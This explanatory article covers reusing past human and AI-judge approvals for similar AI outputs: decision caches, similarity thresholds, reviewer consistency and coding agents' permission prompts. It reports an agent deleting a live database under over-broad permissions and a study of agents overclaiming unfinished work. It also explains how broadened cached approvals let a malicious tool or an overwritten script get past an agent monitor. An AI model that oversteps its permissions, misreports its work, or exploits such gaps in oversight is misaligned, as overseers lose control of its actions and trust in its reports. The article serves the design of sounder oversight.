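# Reusing past oversight judgments for new but similar AI outputs

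## What it means to reuse a judgment

An oversight judgment, or verdict, is a decision by a person or an automated evaluator about whether an AI system's output is acceptable or how good it is. A contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers makes one, and so does a programmer who approves AI-written code. Reusing a judgment means applying an old verdict to a new output because it resembles the one already judged. This saves time and money, but it goes wrong when the two outputs differ in a way that a new review would have caught.

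In software development, for example, a coding agent is an AI system that edits software with little supervision. When it finishes a change, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Reviewers see the change as a "diff", which lists the lines added and removed. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person then inspects the diff, the test results, the reports of automatic code checkers and the project's rules before approving the merge. If the agent opens forty pull requests a week and many of them resemble last week's, the question is whether an earlier approval can replace a new review.

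### Who judges, and what it costs

People are the most expensive judges per verdict. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of a single human preference (a record of which of two answers someone liked better) at roughly $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. An AI judge, a language model that grades outputs according to written instructions, costs less than a cent per verdict. Two cheaper kinds of evaluator also make many of the judgments. A reward model scores an answer to a request with a single number, and a classifier sorts outputs into categories, such as "allowed" and "forbidden". Developers typically build both from earlier verdicts, so using either one already reuses those verdicts.

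Those prices are for quick comparisons. A careful review costs far more, even when a machine does it. The AI reviewers that the company Anthropic introduced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* take about 20 minutes and cost $15–25 per pull request on average. Their findings neither approve nor block the change, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, so a human still has to decide. Anthropic built the tool because code output per engineer had tripled within a year and many pull requests were only being skimmed.

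For many pull requests, the realistic alternative to reusing a past judgment is having no judgment at all. Coding agents now open thousands of pull requests a day, according to *AIDev* (2026), a study of agents on GitHub. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, an average of 34.5% of agents' pull requests were merged without any human review, compared with 30.5% of people's.

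The usual estimate is that about a third of the work repeats, based on the questions people ask. For *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, and ran a script on each person's computer to compare that person's queries with one another. Across more than 27,000 queries, an average of 31% closely resembled something the same person had asked before. Older studies of search engines had found that users resubmit about 33% of queries. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of about a third for web searches and chat logs together, but it relies on *MeanCache* for the chat logs, so this is not an independent measurement.

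However, a question can repeat without the review repeating, and the rate of repeated reviews varies enormously. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed public records of human decisions and counted a repeat only when all the information they had chosen to compare was the same. By that strict test, an earlier decision was available for 0.9% of agents' pull requests, 16.8% of machine-translated passages and 72.0% of suggestions made to writers. Anyone planning to reuse verdicts would have to measure the repeat rate in their own outputs, because the one-third figure is a poor guide to it.

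### Three forms of reuse

The most literal way to reuse a judgment is to look up the old verdict. An operator saves each verdict with a record of what the judge saw, and files this stored judgment under a key, the information used to match new outputs to it. If a new output matches a stored judgment (a hit), the old verdict applies without further review. If nothing matches (a miss), the output goes to fresh review.

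Some keys must match exactly, while others can match approximately, usually by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and items with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can compare two embeddings by treating each as a direction in space and computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Gill and colleagues give the example of two requests for help with a phone that runs down too fast, where one mentions "battery life" and the other a "power source". The requests share hardly any words, but a good embedding puts them close together. The operator sets a similarity threshold, and two items count as a match if their similarity is above it.

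People who use coding agents do something like reusing a judgment when they click "always allow", because that one approval also covers commands the agent has not yet written. Most of the 15 agent systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval at every command or outside call, but some also let the user approve once for a whole session or permanently.

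A judge, human or AI, can also use past cases as precedents, looking at them and their outcomes before deciding the new case. The approval system that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed keeps the full earlier record partly to show it to the reviewer when there is a match. Precedents save less labour than lookup because the judge still has to read the new output, but reading it gives the judge a chance to notice that the old case was different.

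Finally, developers can train a model on past verdicts and use it to judge new outputs. Reward models and safety classifiers are examples. This is called amortization, after the accounting term for spreading a cost over time, because a fixed outlay on labels serves many later decisions. If 10,000 human verdicts cost $5 each and the resulting model scores ten million outputs, the human labour costs half a cent per output. However, a lookup system that finds no similar past case can send the output to a person, whereas a reward model returns a score for any output, and the score alone does not show whether anyone has ever judged that kind of output.

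All three have a history outside AI oversight. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI research that took shape in the 1980s, built programs that solved a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) recounts that search engines have long cached results (kept copies to serve again) because a small set of queries keeps coming back, and that "similarity caches" later extended this to similar queries. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses stretching a small supply of human verdicts over an AI's training, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owners want a result they would be happy with after hours of inspection, but nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot would receive that verdict only occasionally and would otherwise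 learn from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that something close to this worked. They asked people to choose between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, trained a model to predict the choices, and used its predictions to train agents that played Atari games or moved simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

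### When an old verdict still holds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also named the hard part of the scheme, which is learning "the conditions under which those proxies are valid". For stored judgments, the condition is easy to state. A verdict V(o, c, r, t) depends on the output, the circumstances in which it will take effect, the rules in force, and the time. A stored judgment gives the value of V for one old case. Reuse is valid when V has the same value for the new case, meaning that a fresh review would give the same verdict. Otherwise, the result is false reuse.

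Comparing outputs checks only the first of the four. Suppose a reviewer approves a pull request on Monday that raises the time limit on a network request from 5 seconds to 30, and on Thursday the agent opens another with exactly the same diff. Monday's approval may not settle whether to approve the second one. The second may be for the payment service, where customers who wait half a minute tend to press the button twice. The team may have decided on Wednesday that changes to time limits need two approvers. Or the company that receives the requests may have started cutting them all off after ten seconds, so the change no longer does anything useful.

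When the outputs are merely similar, even the first of the four is in doubt. Cui and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can ask for something different from the original. Small differences are riskier in code than in prose, since deleting a "not" can reverse what a program does. Anthropic reports a one-line change to a live service that looked routine, the kind that normally gets a quick approval. Its AI reviewers found that the change would have broken authentication, the step that checks who a user is, and the engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they would not have caught this alone. This case did not involve a reused verdict, but a system that matched new changes to quickly approved old ones by their appearance could easily have approved it.

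Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that a hit is safe only if the key holds every input that bears on the decision, or if an automatic check covers whatever the key leaves out. Their key for pull requests combines the diff in a standardised form, the project it belongs to, a fingerprint of the test and checker results, and the version of the written rules under which the reviewer decided. They also require that the earlier reviewer's authority to approve still be valid. This approach is sound, but somebody has to know in advance which inputs matter, and each input added to the key can only make hits rarer.

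Valid reuse can still yield a wrong verdict, because the condition ensures only that reuse does no worse than a new review. If the first reviewer missed a bug and a second reviewer would miss it too, reuse satisfies the condition but the bug is still accepted.

Fresh reviews of the same case can give different verdicts, because people disagree with one another and with their own judgments from another day. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person's answer was random. A reuse system's rate of disagreement with fresh reviews should therefore be compared with the rate at which two fresh reviews of the same case would differ. If reviewers contradict each other in 5% of cases, a system whose reused verdicts differ from theirs in 5% of cases may be doing about as well as a second reviewer would.

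### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

The harm from false reuse depends on whether the reused judgment was an approval or a rejection. A wrongly reused approval lets through something that a fresh review would have stopped. The faulty code goes into the product, and nobody is due to look at it again because the system has recorded it as approved. A wrongly reused rejection holds back something good and wastes work, but the author of the change usually finds out straight away and can ask for a person to review it. Some wrong rejections do more harm, such as rejecting a security fix, which leaves the vulnerability open.

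Research on caching AI answers offers little help with this distinction, because a stored answer is simply right or wrong for the new question. Cui and colleagues, for instance, use a single error limit, the largest share of queries that an operator allows to receive a wrong reused answer. An operator who reuses verdicts has reason to set two limits, with a looser one for rejections than for approvals. Under a single limit of 1%, the errors could all be blocked typo fixes or all be merged security holes.

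### The break-even sum

Whether reuse is worthwhile depends on the cost *c* of a fresh review, the share *p* of reused verdicts that are false, and the average loss *L* from each false one. Each reuse saves *c* and loses *pL* on average, so reuse is worthwhile as long as *L* is less than *c*/*p*. For example, if a review costs $2 and 1% of reused verdicts are false, a hundred reuses save $200 and produce one false verdict on average, so the average loss from a false verdict must be less than $200.

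*Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Liu, Atalar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison in a rule for cached AI answers, which is to reuse the nearest stored answer only if the expected loss from the mismatch is lower than the cost of generating a new one. The paper assumes that this loss grows with the distance between the two queries' embeddings, and it tests the resulting methods on synthetic data. That simplification seems tolerable for a chatbot's answers but is a bad one for approvals, because the loss then depends on what the approved code does when it runs, and a change very similar to a harmless one can lock every user out.

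The limit on *L*, the average cost of an error, rises with *c*, the cost of a review. When an AI judge can give a fresh verdict for less than a cent, a 1% error rate is worth accepting only if the average error costs less than a dollar, and in most settings the operator may as well judge again. When a review costs $20, the limit is $2,000. This higher limit makes reuse more attractive, but *L* tends to rise with *c* because people often pay for expensive reviews where mistakes are costly.

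*L* is also hard to estimate. If 99 out of a hundred false reuses cost $10 each and the other costs $50,000, the average is about $510, well over the $200 limit. But an operator who had seen only the first few dozen errors would probably have estimated the average at $10 and concluded that reuse was worthwhile.

Calculating the costs of reuse separately for approvals and rejections can show that only one is worth reusing. Suppose a review costs $2, reused judgments of both kinds are wrong 1% of the time, a wrong approval costs $1,000 on average, and a wrong rejection costs $30 in repeated work. Reusing an approval then saves $2 but adds an expected loss of $10, while reusing a rejection saves $2 and adds an expected loss of only 30 cents. This operator should reuse rejections but order a new review whenever reuse would lead to an approval.

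In the sum, *p* is the share of reused verdicts that are wrong, but the error budget that Cui and colleagues use is a share of all queries, including those sent to the model for a fresh answer. A 1% error rate therefore means different things in the two. If a system reuses stored results for a quarter of its cases and keeps to a budget of 1% of all cases, as many as 4% of its reused results can be wrong. The maximum acceptable average cost of an error then falls from $200 to $50.

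## Reusing an approval only on an exact match

To keep false reuse rare, an operator can require a new case to match the old one exactly. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their decision cache this way. It covers approvals given just before an action that is hard to undo, such as merging a pull request or publishing a translation, and it sends every case without an exact match to a person. Their test on public records suggests that the method works well only when the key includes the output under review, which two of their three keys left out.

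### How the decision cache works

The cache draws on a ledger, where software can add records but never change them. For each human decision, the ledger keeps a fixed copy of what the reviewer saw, the decision itself, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the version of the rules and the time. An ordinary log entry such as "Alice approved" is not enough to reuse an approval, because it does not show which version of the change Alice approved or which rules she applied.

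When a new case needs approval, the software looks in the ledger for an earlier decision and runs three tests. The rules version must be the same as when the earlier reviewer decided. The context, meaning the information in the key, must be identical once the software has put both cases into a standard form. The earlier reviewer must also still have enough authority for this approval. The software can confirm this by checking that the reviewer's credential is valid now, that its stated term covers the moment of reuse, or that nobody has revoked it. If Alice has since lost the right to approve changes to the payment service, the software can't reuse her old approvals there, even for identical code.

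A case that fails any of the tests goes to a person. If a record is missing or unusable, the action therefore can't proceed until a person reviews and approves it.

A case that passes gets a new record. This holds a hash of the current output (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the output changes), a hash of the current evidence, the rules version, the result of the authority check and the old decision's place in the ledger. The record must lead back to an original decision made by a person or by an automatic rule that the operator has authorised. A reused approval cannot serve as the source for another.

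A separate program then carries out the action, and only that program holds the credential for it. It compares the output's hash with the one in the record and does not act if the output has changed since the approval. Without this separation the cache would protect little, because coding agents often run with their user's credentials, and an agent that can merge code could merge it without approval.

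### What counts as exact

Comparing raw files would miss many real repeats, because two computers may mark the ends of lines differently or list the changed files in a different order. The software therefore normalizes each code change before comparing it, by sorting the files, standardizing line endings and metadata, and labeling the changed blocks consistently. It keeps spaces as they are unless the rules declare them irrelevant for that type of file. That caution is sensible, since indentation affects what a Python program does, whereas an extra space in a text document rarely matters.

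Since the key also covers the test and checker results, one new checker warning prevents a match, even when the code is identical.

Each normalization step assumes that a certain kind of difference never affects the verdict. If that assumption is wrong, two cases that deserve different verdicts get the same key. Normalizing too little only sends some repeats to a person unnecessarily. An operator who is unsure whether a difference matters should therefore leave it in the key, at least for approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave looser methods, such as comparing the parsed structure of two programs instead of their text, to future work.

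### What the replay found

The repeat rates given earlier come from a replay by Bindschaedler and colleagues of 271,035 decisions, including decisions on translations of Wikipedia articles. The software went through the records chronologically, except for the translations, which had no dates and were taken in file order. For each case, it looked for an earlier decision with the same key and compared it with what the person actually decided in the current case.

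| | Pull requests | Translated passages | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Key, besides the rules version | Project, test and checker results, code change | Source passage, language pair | Preceding text, prompt template |
| Reviews avoided | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all cases | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Disagreement, as a share of reused verdicts | about 4% | about 32% | about 38% |

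The break-even calculation depends on the last row, which divides the disagreement rate by the share of reviews avoided. The 4% for pull requests is rough because it is based on only about 13 disagreements among roughly 300 reused verdicts.

The difference between the columns probably comes from the keys, although the replay did not test this. The code key contains the change that the reviewer judged. The translation key contains the source passage but not the translation, and the suggestion key contains the text before the suggestion but not the suggestion. A fluent translation and a garbled translation of the same sentence therefore get the same verdict. If a writer rejects a suggestion and asks for another at the same spot, the cache would reject the second one too, however good it was, because the preceding text has not changed. Leaving the output out of the key would also help explain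 why those two caches found so many more matches.

The hash of the output in the new record does not solve this problem, because the system never compares it with the hash of the translation that the earlier reviewer read. It only stops anyone from swapping the translation after the approval.

Other explanations are possible. Whether a suggestion suits a story is a matter of taste, and a writer might accept it one day and reject it the next. Verdicts also often match by chance when most of them are the same. If people approved 95% of code changes, two verdicts picked at random would agree about 90% of the time, so a low rate of disagreement on code would not by itself prove that the key was good. Rerunning the replay with the outputs added to the keys would help separate these explanations.

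The savings in the table are estimates of what a cache could achieve. The public records contain no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the replay could not check real credentials, and the full design would allow the same number of reuses or fewer. The researchers also assigned the rules versions themselves when they converted the records. Nobody has compared the system with an existing approval process in live use.

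A disagreement means only that the reused verdict differed from the recorded one, which may itself have been wrong. The measure also ignores severity, so reusing an approval for a slightly awkward translation counts as much as reusing one for a translation that reverses the meaning.

### Skipping review by rule

In a further run, the researchers added rules that approve a whole class of outputs without any earlier verdict. The translation rule skipped review when a passage was short, came from a subject area considered low-risk, used the terms in a glossary and had kept its structure. This avoided another 8.21% of reviews but raised overall disagreement by 5.20 percentage points, so the rule contradicted the recorded decision in about 63% of the cases it skipped. Choosing at random between the two possible decisions, approving or editing the translation, would have contradicted it in about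 50%.

Bindschaedler and colleagues then searched for keywords in the 25,004 disagreements that the cache and the rule produced together. They found that people had smoothed clumsy wording in 1,768 cases, moved phrases in 1,531, and changed a term in 145. The rule's checks could not detect any of these problems. The other 86% of the disagreements remain unexplained, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

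A similar rule for code did much better. It approved pull requests that changed only listed documentation files and passed every check. This raised the share of reviews avoided from 0.9% to 8.5%, and the approval differed from the recorded decision in about 1% of all skipped reviews. A bad sentence in a manual is easy to miss and easy to fix later, so reviewers may have had few reasons to reject such changes. Translators, however, were there to make correct sentences read well, and the translation rule skipped that work.

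### How often people repeat a verdict

Some of a 32% or 38% disagreement rate may come from people contradicting themselves. Suppose a reviewer would approve a borderline output with probability *q* each time it came up. A stored verdict and a fresh one then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If *q* is 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. No key can raise agreement on such outputs above 68% while the cache stores a single verdict for each. Storing the majority verdict from many reviews would raise the limit to 80%, because the cache would then hold the verdict the reviewer usually gives.

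In one small test, people repeated their own earlier judgments in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

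These people contradicted themselves about as often as the reused translation verdicts differed from the recorded ones. If translators are equally inconsistent, that alone could explain the 32%, and a better key would not help much. But choosing between two personal answers is a different task from correcting a translation, and 75 comparisons is a small sample.

People's consistency varies a great deal with what they have to judge. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), reviewers tagged errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips and later tagged some of the same descriptions again. The study measured their consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. For the Italian descriptions, it ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for English-sounding phrases. On their second pass, reviewers found 80% of the English-sounding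 phrases they had tagged before, but only a third of the missing names. This is worrying for reuse because whether a name is missing is hardly a matter of taste, so the reviewers probably overlooked names on one pass or the other. A cache would preserve any errors they missed on the first pass.

Some people's judgments are much more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and every rating repeated after a long delay was within one point of the original. A one-point shift could still turn a pass into a fail if the boundary fell between the two scores.

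People also tend to agree with themselves more than with others. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people relabelled a set of ambiguous pictures after five months. Their old and new scores had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. A cache that reuses Alice's verdicts should therefore produce more disagreement on cases Bob would have reviewed than on cases she would have reviewed herself.

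Extreme reversals also occur. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had given very different scores to exactly the same AI reply. One person had rated a chatbot's ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases with gaps of 15 points or more and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion to report. These cases show how far a verdict can move, but because the researchers selected them for inconsistency, they can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen.

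None of these studies measured how often people repeat their approval of a code change when they review it again, which an operator would need to know to interpret the pull-request results. The operator could measure this by giving reviewers a few old cases again without telling them which ones.

### How often AI judges repeat a verdict

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word, so an AI judge should give the same verdict every time, but in practice its verdicts often vary. One likely reason is that servers process many requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic.

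The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison at temperature zero with nothing changed. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so an operator who looked only at average scores would have thought the judge very stable.

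Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on the same items. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to decide whether AI agents had honestly reported work they had left incomplete. It judged 774 reports eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. Individual verdicts matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

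Judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at temperature one. An operator therefore has to measure the consistency of their own judge at the settings they use.

Any measurement of an AI judge's consistency has to switch off stored answers, because otherwise the second run could return the first run's verdicts and show perfect consistency. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a judge twice on 82 pairs, bypassing its response cache the second time, and the judge gave the same verdict on 71 of them (86.6%).

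Outcomes change more often when the two answers score closely. In Yorke's test, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a repeat when another run had scored the answers as equal, but only about 5% changed when that run had shown a large difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated comparisons 50 times with two older OpenAI models and also found that consistency was uneven. On about half of the 29 questions, only 2.9% of verdicts differed from the majority, compared with 23.6% on the rest. On average, it took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

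A cache could use this by storing how clear each verdict was, then reusing the clear ones. It could send close calls for fresh review or store the majority of several verdicts for them. Extra verdicts from an AI judge are cheap, and an operator pays for them only once per stored case. The human results above also support this approach, but less strongly, because people reversed even their "much better" choices about a quarter of the time.

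A consistent judge is not necessarily a good one. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give its verdict without reasoning first, outcomes changed on 5.6% of prompts from one run to the next. But 41.6% of outcomes differed from those of the judge that reasoned first, mostly because the new version declared many more ties. In an earlier round of tests, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes. For an AI judge, the key should therefore include the model and its full instructions as well as the rules it applies. Otherwise, a small edit to the instructions could leave the cache full of verdicts that the current judge would not give.

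### From one action to a whole class

Exact matching is especially hard to sustain with coding agents because they ask for permission so often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file edit or command. People soon stop reading them, much as web users have been found to click past more than 90% of browser security warnings. An "always allow" button reduces the prompts by removing information from the key. Approving one command with one set of arguments may then cover that command with any arguments, and approving one edit may cover every edit in the folder.

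The survey found that such permissions tend only to grow, because no product has a principled way to narrow them. It also describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. The survey attributes the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task. Nobody had approved the deletion itself, but the permission was broad enough to allow it.

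*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) measures the savings and risks of two degrees of widening. The system intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A language model judges whether a request is safe and whether the agent's task needs it. An average task produced 28,167 requests, and having the model judge every one would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13. A fixed list of harmless operations settled 96.69% of them and two caches settled another 3.28%, which left fewer than eight for the model. The caches reused each of the model's verdicts more than a hundred times on average.

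The exact cache is the narrower of the two. Its key consists of the operation, the file or other resource, and whether the request is to read or write. Once the model has allowed or refused a program's request to write to a certain file, later requests to write to that file get the same verdict. AgentBouncer discards all these verdicts when the agent finishes its task, because a request that makes sense when installing software may be suspicious when editing a manual.

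Even this key omits information that the model used. The model was given the command that was running and the agent's reason for running it, but the cache ignores both, so a malicious tool can benefit from a permission that the model gave to a harmless one. The key also includes a file's name but not its contents. Joos and Pradel point out that an attacker could overwrite a script after the model had allowed it to run, and the cache would then allow the altered script. They argue that the damage would be limited, since the script would still need permission for anything new it tried to do, such as deleting a file or contacting a server. This safeguard works only because AgentBouncer checks low-level actions, so a system that approved whole scripts without checking what they did as they ran would lack it.

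The promotion cache goes further by letting the model extend an approval to a whole folder. In one case, a test program tried to write a temporary file, and the model allowed it to write anywhere in the temporary folder for that test run, to cover similar files likely to follow. The model is instructed to do this only if everything in the folder is equally safe, and never if the folder also holds passwords or unrelated files. It can widen permissions but not refusals, and an earlier refusal for a particular file still applies inside an approved folder.

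When the model grants permission for a whole folder, it approves access to files it has never considered. In one test, a harmless search command tried to read a file listing the computer's active processors. The model allowed this and extended the permission to all of /sys, a large directory of information about the system. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without any check. Joos and Pradel count this as one of two attacks, out of 340, that succeeded because of the caches. Another 34 succeeded for other reasons.

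The setting revealed only how much memory the computer reserves for recovering from a crash, and the model allowed the same request when it judged it afresh in other tests. This may not have been false reuse as defined here, because a new review might well have reached the same verdict. The low count is encouraging evidence about ordinary attacks, but weaker evidence about an attacker who understands the caches and tries to obtain a broad permission first, since none of the 340 attacks was designed to do that.

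Permissions can also widen by accident as they pass from one program to another. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks only that the permission is genuine, so it would deliver any document to anyone. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the user the exact limits of an approval, recording which version the user agreed to, and checking later actions against it. Within those limits, one approval could cover several related steps, which would reduce the number of prompts.

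An exact match can be too broad when the user meant the approval to apply only once. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item. If the shop's reply does not arrive, the agent may send the same order again, and the user may end up with two items. The second order matches the approved one in every detail, but the first may already have gone through. The cache needs to record how much of the permission the agent has used, including orders whose outcome is still unknown. It also has to check and update that record in a single step, or two agents working in parallel could each use the same approval.

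## Similarity thresholds and limits on the error rate

An exact match fails if an agent renames a single variable. Matching by similarity catches these near-repeats but also matches outputs that only look alike, so researchers have designed caches that try to keep the resulting error rate below a chosen limit. Almost all their measurements come from caches of AI answers, where an error is a stored answer that doesn't fit the new question. An operator can learn from these measurements how well each method controls errors, but not how often a reused verdict would be wrong.

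### A fixed threshold

A basic similarity cache finds the stored query with the highest cosine similarity to each new query (its nearest neighbour) and reuses the stored answer if the similarity reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise, it sends the new query to the language model and stores the answer. Operators usually use a default threshold such as 0.8 or try a few values in advance.

In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) tested fixed thresholds on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches. The table shows how many queries hit the cache and how many of those hits were wrong.

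| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: hit rate | Chatbot prompts: share of hits that were wrong | Web searches: hit rate | Web searches: share of hits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11% | 85.6% | 40% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 7% | 28.1% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 7% | 10.9% | 13% |

The hit rates for chatbot prompts are unusually high because a language model wrote most of the prompts as paraphrases of 3,500 originals. Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved those hits without making them more reliable. Faulty labels may partly explain the lack of improvement. After a blinded human check, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that about 80% of the hits labeled as errors between those two thresholds were reusable, so the true error rates are probably lower than those in the table.

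A fixed threshold also lets through more errors as the cache fills. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested a threshold of 0.99 on web searches. After 150,000 searches, 1.7% of all queries had received a wrong answer, and the rate was still rising. A fuller cache is more likely to hold an entry similar enough to match, whether or not its answer is right. An operator who tests a threshold on a nearly empty cache will therefore underestimate the error rate once the cache fills.

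### What no threshold can separate

Suppose a reviewer has approved a clean-up script containing the command `find /backups -mtime +30 -delete`, which deletes backups more than 30 days old. An agent later submits the same script with one character changed, so that `+30` becomes `-30`. The new script deletes every backup from the past 30 days and keeps the older ones, so it should be rejected even though it is almost identical to the approved script.

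Suppose the agent also submits a safe version of the original, with new comments, different file names and an extra line that logs what it deleted. The old approval should apply to that version, but it may well be further from the approved script in embedding space than the dangerous one is. If so, no threshold can classify both new scripts correctly.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for cached answers, and the same argument applies to the scripts. Let *s*(safe) and *s*(dangerous) be the similarities of the two new scripts to the approved one, with *s*(dangerous) ≥ *s*(safe). If a threshold *T* admits the safe script, then *s*(safe) ≥ *T*, so *s*(dangerous) ≥ *T* and the threshold admits the dangerous script too. Any threshold high enough to exclude the dangerous script therefore also excludes the safe one.

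Real queries contain many such pairs. Xin and Abouelseoud give the examples of pausing and cancelling a subscription, and questions about George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush. Schroeder and colleagues compared valid and invalid matches among 45,000 classification prompts and found average similarities of 0.84 and 0.85, which are too close for any threshold to work well. But they recorded only the matches that their cache checked, which leaves out many that it had already rated with high confidence. The overlap among all matches is therefore probably smaller. On a set of chatbot prompts, they found that the chance of a correct match rose steadily with similarity.

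The best threshold also varied across stored prompts, from 0.71 to 1.0. Giving each entry its own threshold helps because a strict setting for one entry no longer blocks good matches to another. It can't help with the two clean-up scripts, since both match the same entry.

### What an embedding leaves out

Cosine similarity is only one way to compare embeddings, and a cleverer comparison might do better. Zhang and colleagues argue that there is a limit to this too. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about anything the data did not already reveal. Let *X* be the full text of both queries and the stored answer, *Z* the two queries' embeddings, and *Y* whether reuse is valid. Then

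*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*).

Here *I*(*Y*; *Z*) is the mutual information between *Y* and *Z*, or how much knowing the embeddings reduces uncertainty about whether reuse is valid. The last term is how much the text would further reduce that uncertainty once the embeddings are known. If that term is above zero, the embeddings have lost relevant information, and no method that uses only embeddings can recover it. In the extreme case, both clean-up scripts would have identical embeddings, and every such method would have to treat them alike.

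A test on human verdicts suggests that the loss can be large in practice. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, a moderation system they built for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that classifies new posts by matching them to old ones that moderators have labelled. They tried three ways of preparing 2,000 posts for the same embedding model. Embedding the posts whole gave precision (the share of the system's labels that were right) and recall (the share of each kind of post that it found) of 65–69%. Embedding a summary raised both to 73–75%. Embedding suspicious phrases copied from the post, together with its topic and main claim, raised them to 85–88%.

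The full posts contained everything the moderators needed, so the problem lay in the embedding or in how the system compared embeddings. The test can't show which, but the remedy is the same for both. Before embedding an output, an operator should pick out the parts that determine its verdict, such as which files the clean-up script deletes.

A cache can also check the text of a likely match before using it. Xin and Abouelseoud added a small language model that checked the stored answer against the new query whenever the similarity was between 0.80 and 0.97. They calculated that a perfect checker would raise the hit rate by up to 21 percentage points on chatbot prompts and 28 on web searches, at the same error rate as a fixed threshold. An untrained checker gained one to three points on the prompts and did worse than a fixed threshold on the searches. After training on labelled matches from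 the same data, the checker beat a fixed threshold in all 18 settings tested, across three data sets, by at most seven points. The training used about 11,000 labelled matches for the prompts and 60,000 for the searches.

They also tested a rule that takes less computation and rejects a match if the main verbs differ. It rejects a match between "pause" and "cancel" but not between "convert audio to video" and "convert video to audio". The checker was worse at separating valid from invalid matches among those that passed the rule, because the rule had already removed the easier invalid ones. This does not mean the rule increased errors.

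A model that ranks matches well can still have low precision. Baral and colleagues compared ten models that rescore likely matches on a standard ranking score and on precision averaged over all hit rates. A perfect model would have scored 0.81 for precision. One model scored 0.82 for ranking but only 0.29 for precision, compared with an average of 0.38 for plain embedding models. The likely cause was its training, which bunched its scores together, so no threshold gave both many hits and few errors. An operator should therefore measure precision at the hit rate they intend to use.

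### vCache: a correctness curve for each entry

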